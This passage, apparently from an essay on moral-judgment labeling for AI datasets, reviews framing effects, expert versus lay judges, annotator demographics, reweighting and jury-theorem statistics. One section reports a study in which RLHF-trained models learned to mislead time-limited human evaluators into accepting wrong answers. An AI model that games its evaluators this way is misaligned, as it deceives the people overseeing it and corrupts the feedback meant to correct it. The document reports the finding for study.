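Labeling projects that let annotators compare answers before finalizing them therefore risk raising agreement without making anyone better informed. They could instead give annotators the extra facts privately. Konow's spectators read additional facts about their cases without any discussion, and their answers moved closer together. To measure what discussion adds, a project could randomly assign annotators to get the facts, the discussion, both or neither.

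### Annotators who cannot check an AI's answer

Many annotators now judge answers written by AI models, and to do this they need to know whether the answers are true. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models by a standard method that rewards answers people are likely to approve of, then gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading questions and 18.3 points on programming problems.

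Both tasks have right answers, so Wen and colleagues could count the mistakes. Moral advice often depends on facts too. Suppose a model's answer is that patient B should not get the kidney because transplants nearly always fail in people who have been heavy drinkers. An annotator with no medical knowledge and only a few minutes can judge whether the conclusion follows, but not whether the claim is true. If the model has merely assumed that B is still drinking, *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* suggests that its answer may show no sign of the assumption.

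Training on these annotators' approval would make the problem worse, because it would reward the model for the false claims they missed. More time, reference material or a doctor on the panel would help more than a larger panel, at least when somebody knows to look for the missing facts.

### Deciding which facts count

In every experiment described here, a researcher chose which facts to add. Testing facts one at a time can miss those that matter only in combination. If people read only that someone took a friend's car without asking and that an ambulance was parked outside the house, the ambulance would probably not affect their judgment. It would matter if they also knew that the friend had collapsed. Ten facts that may or may not hold produce 1,024 versions of a case, and an ideal judge would know more than ten facts.

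Researchers also need a way to tell which facts are relevant, and a fact can change a judge's verdict without being relevant. Konow's definition of relevance would count a victim's race as relevant if it swayed spectators. The method of Pyatkin and colleagues has the same weakness, since they rewarded their program for any question whose answer changed Delphi's verdict.

Outcomes are a harder example because thoughtful people disagree about whether they should affect blame. Two drivers each glance at a phone, and one hits a cyclist. According to the research summarized in *Wrongness and Blame Judgments and Their Dynamics*, people give great weight to intention but also judge an act more harshly when it causes harm. Experiments like those in *Which Matters More* can measure the two effects separately by telling one story in four versions, with or without a bad intention and with or without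 a bad result. They cannot show whether the driver who hit the cyclist deserves more blame. Someone who thinks luck should not affect blame would want annotators to judge before they learn the outcome.

Designers sometimes have good reason to hide facts that an ideal judge would know. Almost all the participants in the kidney interviews volunteered that race, sex and religion should play no part in the decision. An ideal judge could know a patient's race and give it no weight. Real annotators might not manage that, so a project that leaves race out gives them less information to keep them more impartial. But race can be connected with facts that do matter, such as how long a patient has waited for a suitable donor, and the project would then have to include those facts separately.

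Firth avoided choosing which facts to give his judge by giving the judge every fact. A project could let its annotators request facts before they give a verdict, but they would still have to know what to ask. Ana, for example, would not have asked why B's kidneys failed, because she thought she already knew.

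## Comparisons of experts with lay judges

Experts help with cases that depend on technical facts. A kidney doctor, for example, would have known to ask about patient B's illness. Many of the everyday cases in moral datasets don't depend on such facts. The experts on those cases, if there are any, are presumably moral philosophers, who spend their careers judging hard cases and defending their verdicts.

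When experiments showed that irrelevant details sway ordinary people's moral judgments, many philosophers replied that trained philosophers would do better, much as mathematicians do better at math. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) calls this the expertise defense. Researchers can test it without knowing which verdicts are right. They change a detail that should make no difference, then compare how much philosophers' and other people's judgments change.

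### The order and wording of dilemmas

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave pairs of dilemmas to philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities, and varied which case in a pair came first. One pair was the switch and footbridge dilemmas. Other pairs contrasted a drunk driver who hits a tree with one who hits a girl, and snatching a drowning person's life vest with failing to offer him one.

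The order of two trolley dilemmas affected philosophers' ratings about as much as those of people outside universities. When the switch dilemma came first, 54 percent of philosophers rated diverting the trolley and pushing the stranger as equally good or bad. When the footbridge dilemma came first, 73 percent did. Among people outside universities, the figures were 53 and 68 percent. Diverting the trolley seems fairly acceptable on its own, but people who have just condemned the push tend to rate the two actions similarly. They may do this to be consistent, in which case they give the switch a rating they would not have given if they had seen it first.

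A second study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), gave philosophers a better chance to avoid bias. The researchers recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. They used dilemmas that most philosophers would recognize. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made that half wait 15 seconds before answering.

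One dilemma came from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. Program A saves 200 of them for certain, and program B has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read how many people would be saved, and others read how many would die. Among philosophers, 32 percent chose program B with the "saved" wording and 79 percent chose it with the "die" wording, so at least 47 percent would have answered differently if they had read the other version. For the other academics, that minimum was 40 percent, and the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

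Reflection did change some answers. People in the reflection group took about twice as long, typically a minute or more per case, and rated the two trolley cases alike less often (39 percent, compared with 54). But the order and wording swayed them just as much. Philosophers who called themselves experts on these problems, or who said they already had stable opinions about them, were swayed no less than the others. When the switch dilemma came second, the share who rated the trolley cases alike rose from 26 to 56 percent among specialists in ethics and from 42 to 52 percent among the other philosophers. The difference between these two groups could also be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that specializing helps.

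Philosophers spend far more than a minute on a case in their own work, while participants in the kidney studies spent much less than a minute on each pair. A project that hired philosophers to label cases as quickly as those participants did should not expect the careful thought that a seminar allows.

Some researchers think people have a good reason to respond to the wording. David Mandel argues that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option better than saving exactly 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that, if so, people should give the same answers to a case wherever it appears. But their answers moved closer to an even split when they had just read a similar case with the opposite wording.

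### Actors, observers and other tests

An impartial judge would judge her own actions by the same standards as a stranger's. To test whether people do this, Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, used a story in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers, and their captain offers a visitor the "privilege" of killing one so that the rest go free. Some participants read that they were the visitor, and others read that the visitor was a man called Jim. The researchers also gave philosophers a version of the switch dilemma that Nadelhoffer and Feltz (2008), in *The Actor–Observer Bias and Moral Intuitions*, had given to students.

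| What changed | Answer | Philosophers | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch first → footbridge first | The two acts are equally good or bad | 54% → 73% | 53% → 68% (people outside universities) |
| "Saved" → "die" | Choose the gamble | 32% → 79% | 43% → 83% (other academics) |
| "You" → "Jim" | The visitor must shoot one villager | 36% → 9% | 19% → 53% (students) |
| "You" → "John" | The bystander may divert the trolley | 89% → 64% | 65% → 90% (students) |

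In the last two rows, students demanded more of Jim than of themselves, while philosophers demanded more of themselves than of Jim. The difference was equally large in both groups.

This finding is much weaker than the ones about order and wording. It is based on the answers of 62 philosophers in the villagers case and 49 in the trolley case. In 2018, a team repeated Nadelhoffer and Feltz's experiment and did not get the same result. Horvath and Wiegmann, who ran a larger test, think the effect probably doesn't exist in either group. Even if it does, it may not be a bias, because a reader knows more about her own motives and abilities than about Jim's and might reasonably judge the two of them differently. Tobia and colleagues answer that philosophers who make this argument would have to show that their flattering beliefs about their own motives are true.

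Horvath and Wiegmann tested five effects on philosophers and laypeople. In one case, a man can make a noise that draws a shark away from five swimmers and toward a fisherman. Participants said whether he should do it, with the result described either as "the five swimmers being saved" or as "the fisherman being killed". The wording clearly affected laypeople's answers but not philosophers'. The Tversky and Kahneman wording affected both groups.

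Across all five cases, the changes affected laypeople somewhat more than philosophers, but the difference was not significant. The researchers think philosophers had a genuine advantage in the shark case, which is plausible but uncertain. Wiegmann said in a discussion of the results that the effect on laypeople would no longer be significant after correcting for testing five cases, although he would bet that it holds up. He and Horvath point out that nobody could have predicted without experiments which effects philosophers would resist. A project could therefore trust philosophers to resist a particular distortion only if someone has already tested whether they do.

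### How many verdicts a frame changes

In this research, a frame is a feature of the presentation that should not matter, such as wording or order. In a meta-analysis of 146 experiments with 49,564 people, McDonald (2021) found that switching between positive and negative wording shifts moral judgments by 0.50 standard deviations on average, or 0.22 after correcting for unpublished studies. Many philosophers conclude from framing effects that moral intuitions are unreliable. In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) replies that most people would give the same verdict in either frame.

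One of her examples is an experiment about a man who lies to sell a faulty car. Participants judged him both as a stranger to the buyer and as her friend. When the stranger case came first, 88 percent rated the lie to the friend as worse, compared with 66 percent when the friend case came first. If each group had 100 people, chance would produce a gap this large less than one time in a thousand. But the gap could arise even if the order changed the verdicts of only 22 people in 100. Statistical significance shows that the effect is not zero, but the order may still leave most people's verdicts unchanged.

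Demaree-Cotton did this subtraction for every suitable experiment she knew of. In the experiments where the frame had a significant effect, an average of 80 percent of verdicts would have stayed the same under the other frame. McDonald's figures fit this fairly well. If half of people approve of an act, a shift of 0.50 standard deviations raises the share to 69 percent, and a shift of 0.22 raises it to 59 percent.

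The 80 percent is a best case because subtraction cancels out changes in opposite directions. In the car example, at least 22 percent of verdicts change, but the data would be the same if 34 percent of people changed one way and 12 percent the other, for a total of 46 percent. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) therefore argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that researchers must show both versions to the same people. They did so for four kinds of frame and concluded that their results strengthen the case against some moral judgments. Such a study must also allow for the fact that people reverse some verdicts within a week even when the case stays the same.

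Demaree-Cotton also left out experiments that asked what to do rather than what was morally right, including the classic version of the disease case. These are different questions, but some labeling tasks ask what to do. Participants in the kidney studies, for example, chose a patient, so the large shifts in the disease case may better predict how they would respond to a change of wording.

Whether 80 percent is good enough depends on the purpose. Demaree-Cotton asks whether people are justified in trusting their intuitions without further argument, and she thinks 80 percent may well be enough for that. An ideal judge would score 100 percent. If the framing determines 20 percent of verdicts and half of the annotators see each version, at least 10 percent of the verdicts are wrong, except where the case is a tie. If everyone sees the same version, as in most datasets, the framing could push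 all 20 percent toward the wrong verdict, which is enough to turn a 60 percent majority into a 40 percent minority.

Writing each case in two ways and giving each version to half the panel would at least reveal the problem. Hiring philosophers probably wouldn't.

### Disagreement among experts

Philosophers also disagree with one another. In the 2015 study, about 60 percent of them endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. At that rate, two philosophers chosen at random would agree about the doctrine 52 percent of the time, barely more than the 50 percent expected by chance. The other academics split similarly, with between 51 and 58 percent in favor. Philosophers argue about the doctrine because it is hard, so these figures are little evidence of how much they disagree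 about easy cases.

*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* notes that medical ethicists also disagree about particular cases, general principles and even whole ethical frameworks. It describes an early program, MedEthEx, that learned from a medical ethicist. For each case, such as a patient refusing treatment, the ethicist rated how strongly four duties applied and said which response was right. The program then worked out a rule that fitted all her answers. Because it needed one definite answer per case, it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and it learned only one person's view.

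If a moral question has a single right answer, two experts who give contradictory verdicts can't both be correct, but their disagreement doesn't reveal which of them is mistaken. Moral philosophers can't test their verdicts the way chess players can test a disputed move by playing it out. As Tobia and colleagues observe, most of the methods philosophers find attractive for checking a moral claim themselves rely on moral intuitions.

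Experts may also disagree without any of them being mistaken. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that reasonable people can disagree about most moral problems above a certain level of complexity. If so, expert disagreement often comes from a difference in values, which will show more clearly when the experts are more careful. Taliaferro, who expects ideal judges to agree, would say that at least one of the experts has missed something.

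Some apparent disagreement among experts may come from the order in which they judge the cases. In the 2012 study, 62 percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect if they had judged the side-effect cases first, compared with 46 percent if they had judged them last. The effect did not appear in the 2015 study, so it may depend on which other cases people see. Disagreement is more likely to reflect a difference in values if it persists when experts have the same facts and each gives the same answer however the cases are presented.

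Taking a vote among the experts doesn't settle the matter, and it can even produce a position that none of them holds. Suppose three ethicists accept that a patient's consent is valid if and only if he understood the risks and nobody pressured him. One thinks that both conditions hold, one thinks that he understood but was pressured, and one thinks that he was not pressured but did not understand. The majority verdicts are that he understood, that nobody pressured him, and that his consent was invalid. Together, these verdicts contradict the rule that all three ethicists accept, even though each ethicist's own views are consistent.

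Snoswell and colleagues would therefore stop scoring AI models against a single correct verdict, except in extreme cases. They would instead check whether a model's verdicts fall within a reasonable range, whether it can justify them, and whether it treats similar cases alike. Someone still has to decide what counts as reasonable, and experts could disagree about that too.

### Lay ratings of expert advice

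Other researchers have asked laypeople to judge an expert's work. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes "The Ethicist" column in the *New York Times*. According to The Decoder, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found the model's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. Nuance was the only quality on which the ratings did not differ significantly. Scientific American reports that the researchers recruited the raters online, so the raters were probably much like the people who label moral datasets.

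The study measured how good the advice seemed to raters. These impressions matter because developers train models on them, but they can't show that the model's advice was better. If Appiah saw a consideration that most people miss, most raters would miss it too and might rate his advice lower for dwelling on it.

Style may also have influenced the raters. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by undergraduates. The raters didn't know which were which, and they rated GPT-4's higher. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the higher ratings to GPT-4's writing style.

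Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, dealt with several of these problems. They showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would imitate his style, and used 20 dilemmas that the newspaper had published after the model's release. They also recruited business students and a panel of academics and clergy with experience in ethics, none of whom knew which advice came from the model.

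Prolific workers found the model's advice more useful than the other advice 59.6 percent of the time, the experts 55.5 percent and the business students 51.3 percent. Only the Prolific workers' figure differs significantly from an even split. Just 11 experts made these choices, so their true preference could plausibly be anywhere from about 34 to 75 percent. The study is therefore too small to show whether experts and laypeople value different things in moral advice. Participants also judged only usefulness, and advice can be useful to a reader without being right.

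### Noticing what matters in a case

Experts might be better than laypeople at some parts of moral judgment and no better at others. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) divided moral judgment into five skills: picking out the morally relevant features of a case, weighting them, saying why they matter, reaching a conclusion, and spotting what further information would help.

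Most moral datasets give annotators little chance to use the first of these skills, because the cases already leave out irrelevant details and use verbs like "steal" or "lie" that make the morally relevant act obvious. To get cases closer to real life, Kilov and colleagues started with unpublished stories, had a language model remove the loaded words and mix the relevant details with irrelevant ones, and had a moral philosopher choose the best twelve.

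Laypeople, professional philosophers and six AI models then answered questions about the twelve cases. For each case, the researchers picked the best answer from a layperson and the best from a philosopher. Finally, 586 Prolific workers compared answers in pairs and said which was better on each skill.

The philosophers did not score significantly higher than the laypeople on any of the five measures. Their largest advantage, in reaching clear conclusions, was tiny, equivalent to winning about 52 or 53 percent of comparisons with lay answers.

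Several features of the design could have hidden a real difference. The best philosopher's answer to each case was chosen from only three, while the best lay answer may have been chosen from four to six, as in the team's previous experiment, which would have favored the lay answers. The comparison included only nine philosophers' answers. The raters were laypeople, and they did not agree very strongly. On average, 73 percent of them sided with the majority on a comparison, but random choices by eight or nine raters would produce about 64 percent.

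The AI models, however, did worse relative to laypeople on the new cases. In the earlier experiment, which used published cases, four of the six models were better than laypeople at picking out relevant features. In the new one, none were, and three were significantly worse. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. It suggests that tidy cases can make a judge, human or AI, look more perceptive than they are, though the two experiments also used different lay answers and different raters.

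Few researchers test this skill. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell and colleagues survey 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of AI models, without involving any new human judges. Of these papers, 52 compare models' judgments with a reference standard, from crowdworkers' labels to experts' judgments. Only 23 look at how models weigh the relevant features of a case, and 3 at whether a model recognizes that it needs more information.

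A judge can notice the right features and still reach the wrong verdict. In the invented kidney case, an ethicist might list the years of life at stake, the waiting times and the unstated cause of B's illness, then give one of them far too much weight. David noticed less and chose B only because B had waited longer. If B has the stronger claim, David's label is right and the ethicist's may be wrong, although she would be much more useful to the person writing the case descriptions.

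Researchers could test that usefulness more fairly, without relying on raters' impressions. They could remove a fact that makes a large difference to a case, such as the cause of B's kidney failure, and let philosophers, doctors and crowdworkers ask a limited number of questions before judging. Comparing how often each group asks for the missing fact would show whether experts find what others overlook, even in cases with no agreed verdict.

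## Surveys of demographic skew among annotators

Most annotators are laypeople, but they are not a cross-section of the public. This skew affects a dataset only if overrepresented groups judge differently from underrepresented ones. If 70 percent of a pool were landlords, it would be a poor source of verdicts on evictions, but an excess of left-handed people would presumably not change its verdicts on lying.

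### Who the annotators are

Often nobody outside a labeling project knows the demographics of its annotators. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, cite a review of 63 datasets of offensive language, only 12 of which came with detailed information about the annotators. The public release of Social Chemistry 101 did not include this information either.

The fullest descriptions of annotators' demographics come from projects designed to compare groups, most of which asked about offensive or unsafe text rather than right and wrong. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked two pools of Americans how offensive and how racist they found social media posts (*Annotators with Attitudes*, 2021). Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues had people judge whether a chatbot's replies were safe (*DICES Dataset*, 2023). Pei and Jurgens's POPQUORN dataset includes ratings of how offensive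 Reddit comments are. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes the users of its driverless-car experiment who filled in an optional survey.

| Pool | People | Gender | Other traits | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine, by Awad and colleagues, 2018 | 492,921 | Mostly men | Mostly college-educated and in their 20s and 30s | Anyone who visited the website |
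| Sap and colleagues, 2021, first study | 641 | 54% women | 85% white, 13% Black; 59% liberal, 29% conservative | Screened for racial and political variety |
| Sap and colleagues, 2021, second study | 173 | 45% women | 76% white, 20% Black; 54% liberal, 30% conservative | Screened for racial and political variety |
| DICES, all-American part, by Aroyo and colleagues, 2023 | 104 | 55% women | 24% white, 22% Black, 21% Latino, 20% Asian; 47% from Generation Z | Aimed for equal groups |
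| POPQUORN, by Pei and Jurgens, 2023 | 1,484 | Same mix as the US | Same mix of ages and races as the US | Matched sample from Prolific |

Sap and colleagues screened for political variety but still got about twice as many liberals as conservatives. DICES is skewed on purpose. Only a quarter of its raters are white, although white people are a majority in the United States, which makes it easier to compare ethnic groups but harder to say what Americans as a whole think. POPQUORN comes closest to the US population, but only on the three traits that Prolific matched. Its annotators could still differ from other Americans in politics or education, and all of them had chosen to do online tasks.

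A large sample doesn't prevent skew either. The Moral Machine had more than 2.3 million users, but the map of their locations in PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians?* has large gaps in Africa, South America, Asia and the Middle East.

Some of the demographic gaps among annotators come from the tools. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation published between 2020 and 2025, reports that about 60 percent of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone, on which most annotation tasks don't work. Researchers then remove more people during analysis. According to one study in the review, 42 percent of experiments dropped minorities because their groups were too small to analyze.

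### Gaps between groups

Pei and Jurgens had 262 people rate 50 Reddit comments each, from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive). Black participants rated the same comments about 0.29 points higher than white participants did, and people aged 60 to 64 rated them about 0.31 points higher than the youngest adults did. Men's and women's ratings did not differ detectably.

*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalyzed these ratings and found no clear average difference between any of the groups. The original analysis allowed for some comments being more offensive than others, but not for some people being harsher than others. Someone who is harsh about everything supplies 50 harsh ratings, so two or three such people can make a whole small group look harsh. The reanalysis gave each annotator a separate baseline. Its method also shrinks small, uncertain effects toward zero,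 so the gaps may exist even though 262 people are too few to establish them. It did find that the older the annotators were, the more a comment's hateful words raised their ratings.

Attitudes mattered more than race in the first study by Sap and colleagues, where all 641 people rated the same 15 posts. On average, Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white annotators rated them 3.59. Ratings of these posts had a correlation of −0.51 with scores on a scale of racist beliefs, which means those scores explained 26 percent of the variance in the ratings. Political leaning explained 14 percent, and by a rough calculation gender explained 2 or 3 percent and race 1 percent.

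The 26 percent is less surprising given that the scale measures, among other things, whether people deny that racial inequality exists, and one of the posts plays down anti-Black racism. Anyone who agrees with the post is unlikely to find it offensive. But more conservative annotators and those with more racist beliefs tended to rate posts in African American English as *more* toxic. A pool with too few conservatives would therefore produce labels that are too harsh on some posts and too mild on others.

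Averages for one trait can also hide differences between subgroups. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) found no clear effect of gender alone on the safety ratings in DICES. Among Asian raters, women reported fewer safety problems than men, while among white and South Asian raters, women reported more.

The skew toward young men among Moral Machine users probably did little to change the overall direction of the results. Awad and colleagues tested six user traits, including age, gender, income and religiosity, and all the estimated effects were below 0.1. By comparison, the chance that users would spare young characters was 0.49 higher than the chance that they would spare elderly ones. None of the six traits reversed any of the nine preferences studied.

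Awad and colleagues regard differences between countries as a bigger obstacle to common rules. They sorted 130 countries into three clusters. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the "Eastern" cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the "Southern" cluster, which is largely Latin American. Users chose to take part, so some of this could reflect who visits such a website in each country. But countries culturally further from the United States also tended to differ more from it in their moral preferences, with a correlation of 0.49, which suggests that recruitment alone doesn't explain the clusters.

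### The share of disagreement that demographics explain

Even a real gap between groups may account for little of the disagreement among annotators. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the variation in labels a single trait, such as age or race, explained when many people labeled the same text. No trait explained more than 1.7 percent in DICES, 2.6 percent in POPQUORN, or 6.2 percent in D3CODE, a dataset with annotators from several world regions. Two annotators agreed 63 to 71 percent of the time overall, and belonging to the same group changed this by at most 3.1 percentage points.

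Such percentages depend on what else is in the comparison. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92 percent of the variation in sexism labels to differences between the tweets, leaving 8 percent for demographics and everything else. Yet in the same data, the odds of calling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times higher for Black annotators than for white ones. At that ratio, if half of white annotators called a tweet sexist, about 85 percent of Black annotators would. The gap would be small on tweets that nearly everyone judges the same way, and a dataset may consist mostly of those.

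Knowing more about people explains more of the variation in their ratings, at least for emotions. In *iNews* (2025), people rated how strongly news posts affected them. The news explained 13.1 percent of the variation, and adding a long list of details about each person raised this to 28.6 percent. Knowing just which person gave the rating explained slightly more, 31.7 percent.

### Group averages and individual verdicts

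Even if groups differ, a person's demographics may not help predict her labels. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans. The researchers built a program that learned each annotator's habits separately, then added a component shared by everyone of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. This did not significantly improve predictions, and assigning people to random groups worked just as well.

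In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict individual annotators' labels on five tasks, including politeness and offensiveness. Demographics improved the predictions somewhat for annotators whose other labels were in the training data, but hardly at all for new annotators. The improvement was mainly for people whose combination of traits was unique in the data, so the model was probably using the traits to identify individuals.

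This is compatible with large gaps between groups. Suppose that 60 percent of people under 40 approve of an act and only 30 percent of older people do. In a pool where 70 percent are under 40, overall approval is 51 percent, and the share of the variance in verdicts that age explains is

0.7 × 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.3)² / (0.51 × 0.49) = 0.076

or 7.6 percent. A gap of 30 points is enormous, but people within each age group still disagree with one another far more than the two averages differ.

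A smaller gap may not help predict individuals' judgments at all. If 60 percent of younger people and 55 percent of older people approved, the best guess about anyone would be that she approves, whatever her age. A survey of several thousand people in each group would still clearly show the five-point difference in averages. Concluding that an individual thinks as her group does on average is called the ecological fallacy.

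Wang and colleagues express the same point as a formula, in which a person's label is the sum of a baseline for the text, a shift for her demographic profile, and a personal remainder with variance σ². Averaging over *n* people reduces the variance of the remainder to σ²/*n* but does not reduce the shift. In their tests, demographic information did not improve their trained models' predictions of individual labels. But when these models also reasoned about how the annotator would react to a text, their squared error in estimating the text's average label fell from 0.120 to 0.075.

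### Reweighting a skewed pool

Suppose that the pool in the example is meant to represent a population in which only 40 percent are under 40. Researchers can correct for this with a standard method from surveys called post-stratification. Each annotator in a group gets the weight

w = P / S

where P is the group's share of the population and S is its share of the pool. Younger annotators count 0.4 / 0.7 = 0.57 times each, and older ones count 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 times.

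| | Share of pool | Share of population | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 70% | 40% | 60% |
| 40 and over | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Overall approval | 51% | 42% | |

The raw majority approves of the act and the weighted majority does not, so the label flips, although nobody has changed her mind.

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, apply such weights by copying labels. In this example, each younger annotator's label would appear twice in the training data and each older annotator's seven times. They tested the method on simulated annotators, half of whom were more likely than the others to call a tweet offensive. When the pool had too few of these annotators, models trained on it gave less accurate probabilities that a tweet was offensive, and copying fixed this. Neither the skew nor the correction changed the models'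 yes-or-no answers much. For hate speech, which was rare in the data, copying helped only on the tweets that divided people most. The test also favored the method, because the simulated annotators differed systematically only in the trait that determined the weights.

Weighting makes estimates less precise even when it works. By a standard formula, (Σw)² / Σw², 100 annotators with the weights in the example provide about as much information as 70 from a pool that already matches the population. With five annotators per case, as in most of ETHICS, about 17 percent of panels drawn at random from the example's pool would include nobody over 40, and so would have no older person's verdict to weight.

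Matching on several traits at once makes this worse, as *balance* (2023), a paper describing software for weighting surveys, also notes. Five age bands, two sexes, four ethnic groups and three levels of education make 120 combinations, and Social Chemistry 101 had 137 workers, just over one per combination on average.

Weighting can't correct for a group that is missing from the pool, because calculating the group's weight would mean dividing by its share of the pool, which is zero. The Moral Machine's users can't be weighted to represent places where nobody took part.

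Weighting also assumes that each group's annotators judge like the rest of the group. Older people who do online tasks may be unlike other older people. Suppose that 60 percent of older people approve of the act, but only 30 percent of the older annotators do. True approval is then 60 percent, and weighting has moved the estimate further from the truth, from 51 to 42 percent.

Eckman and colleagues point out that the weights have to use a trait that affects the verdicts, and that annotators don't always describe themselves accurately. In the data from Sap and colleagues, weighting by race would leave most of the effect of a political skew in place. Weighting by politics would remove more of it, but researchers would need to ask annotators about their politics and have reliable population figures to compare against.

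### Bias or difference in values

Age and nationality are not part of what makes a judge ideal, so a skewed pool of annotators is not in itself further from the ideal than a balanced one. If every annotator were informed, impartial and attentive, and if such people agree, as Taliaferro expects, then a panel of 25-year-olds would give the same verdicts as a panel matched to the census. When groups differ, at least one of them may be missing facts or favoring its own side, or the groups may have different values. Weighting doesn't show which of these explanations is right. The 42 percent in the example estimates what the population thinks, and the population could be wrong.

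In the hypothetical kidney case, patient A is 35 and patient B is 55. Annotators under 40 might sympathize more easily with A. If so, a pool of young annotators would share a bias toward A. Adding older annotators would introduce an opposing bias, but the balance between the two would depend on the country's age structure, which has nothing to do with who should get the kidney.

The anti-Black posts are a stronger example. An ideal judge would know the facts about racial inequality, so she would not excuse a post in the mistaken belief that such inequality doesn't exist. A perfectly representative sample of Americans would include people who deny those facts.

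Munir and colleagues, by contrast, reject treating annotators as faulty instruments whose differences need to be removed, which they call the "noisy sensor" fallacy. They argue that we can learn something about the world from disagreement, and that a majority vote tends to replace minority perspectives with a Western, white and male one. They cite a study of simulated juries in which changing the jurors changed 14 percent of verdicts on whether comments were toxic. Aroyo and colleagues also avoid assuming that differences between raters are a bias to remove, though they say the question is open.

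The jury result shows that composition matters, but it doesn't show why. Some of the best evidence in *The Consensus Trap* is about annotators' knowledge rather than their values. In one study, people with direct experience of a subject labeled it more accurately than paid crowdworkers did. In another, people from a region often flagged exaggerated depictions of it as harmful, while outsiders might consider the same depictions representative. "More accurately" implies a right answer, and the people with experience presumably came closer to it because they knew more. On the ideal judge theory, that is a reason to trust their labels over the crowdworkers' rather than record both as equally valid.

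Munir and colleagues would partly agree, since they want projects to choose annotators for relevant experience and consider age, gender and race poor substitutes for it. Demographics explain only small shares of the variance, which supports them on that point. They also warn that workers who fear losing their pay may suppress their own views and guess what the client wants. A demographically diverse pool could therefore still produce uniform labels.

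Researchers could measure how much of a gap between groups comes from missing facts by giving those facts to a random half of each group. Suppose younger annotators choose patient A more often than older ones do, by 30 percentage points without the facts and by 10 points when told why B's kidneys failed and how long each patient would live after a transplant. Missing facts would then account for about two thirds of the gap. To test whether the remaining 10 points come from sympathy with people of one's own age, researchers could make both patients 45 and keep everything else the same, including the years of life each stands to gain. If the 10-point gap remained, a difference in values would be a more likely explanation.

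## Statistical limits on correcting the gaps

Researchers can recruit better annotators or tell them more about each case. They can also try to correct the existing verdicts by calculation, most simply by taking a vote.

### Majorities with and without a shared bias

Suppose nine people judge a case with two possible answers. Each is right 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least five of them are right is

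Σ C(9, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁹⁻ᵏ = 0.90, summing over k from 5 to 9

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of nine. The majority does much better than any one of its members. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if independent judges are each more likely to be right than wrong, a larger majority is more reliable, and its reliability approaches 100 percent as the group grows.

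The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that secret voting does not guarantee independent votes, because people who never speak to each other may still share concepts, misleading evidence or a noisy room. Annotators on a project all read the same description, and in the invented kidney case that description left all five with the same false belief about patient B.

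Now suppose a shared bias cuts each judge's chance of being right to 40 percent on a fifth of the cases, and nothing else about the judges changes.

| Judges | Majority right on ordinary cases | Majority right on biased cases | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 64% |
| 9 | 90% | 27% | 77% |
| 31 | 99% | 13% | 82% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 2% | 80% |

Accuracy peaks at around 30 judges and then falls back toward 80 percent, because a bigger panel is more certain to follow the bias. Going from 31 judges to 1,000 would cost more than 30 times as much and make the labels slightly worse.

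It is hard to tell which cases the bias affects. A manager who knew could reverse the majority's judgment on those cases and, with 101 judges, would be right on about 98 percent of them.

### Votes that fit two explanations

Suppose 60 percent of a very large panel choose patient A. Perhaps A has the stronger claim and each judge had a 60 percent chance of seeing it. Or perhaps B has the stronger claim and a shared bias left each judge with a 40 percent chance. If k of n judges choose A, the probability of their particular set of votes is

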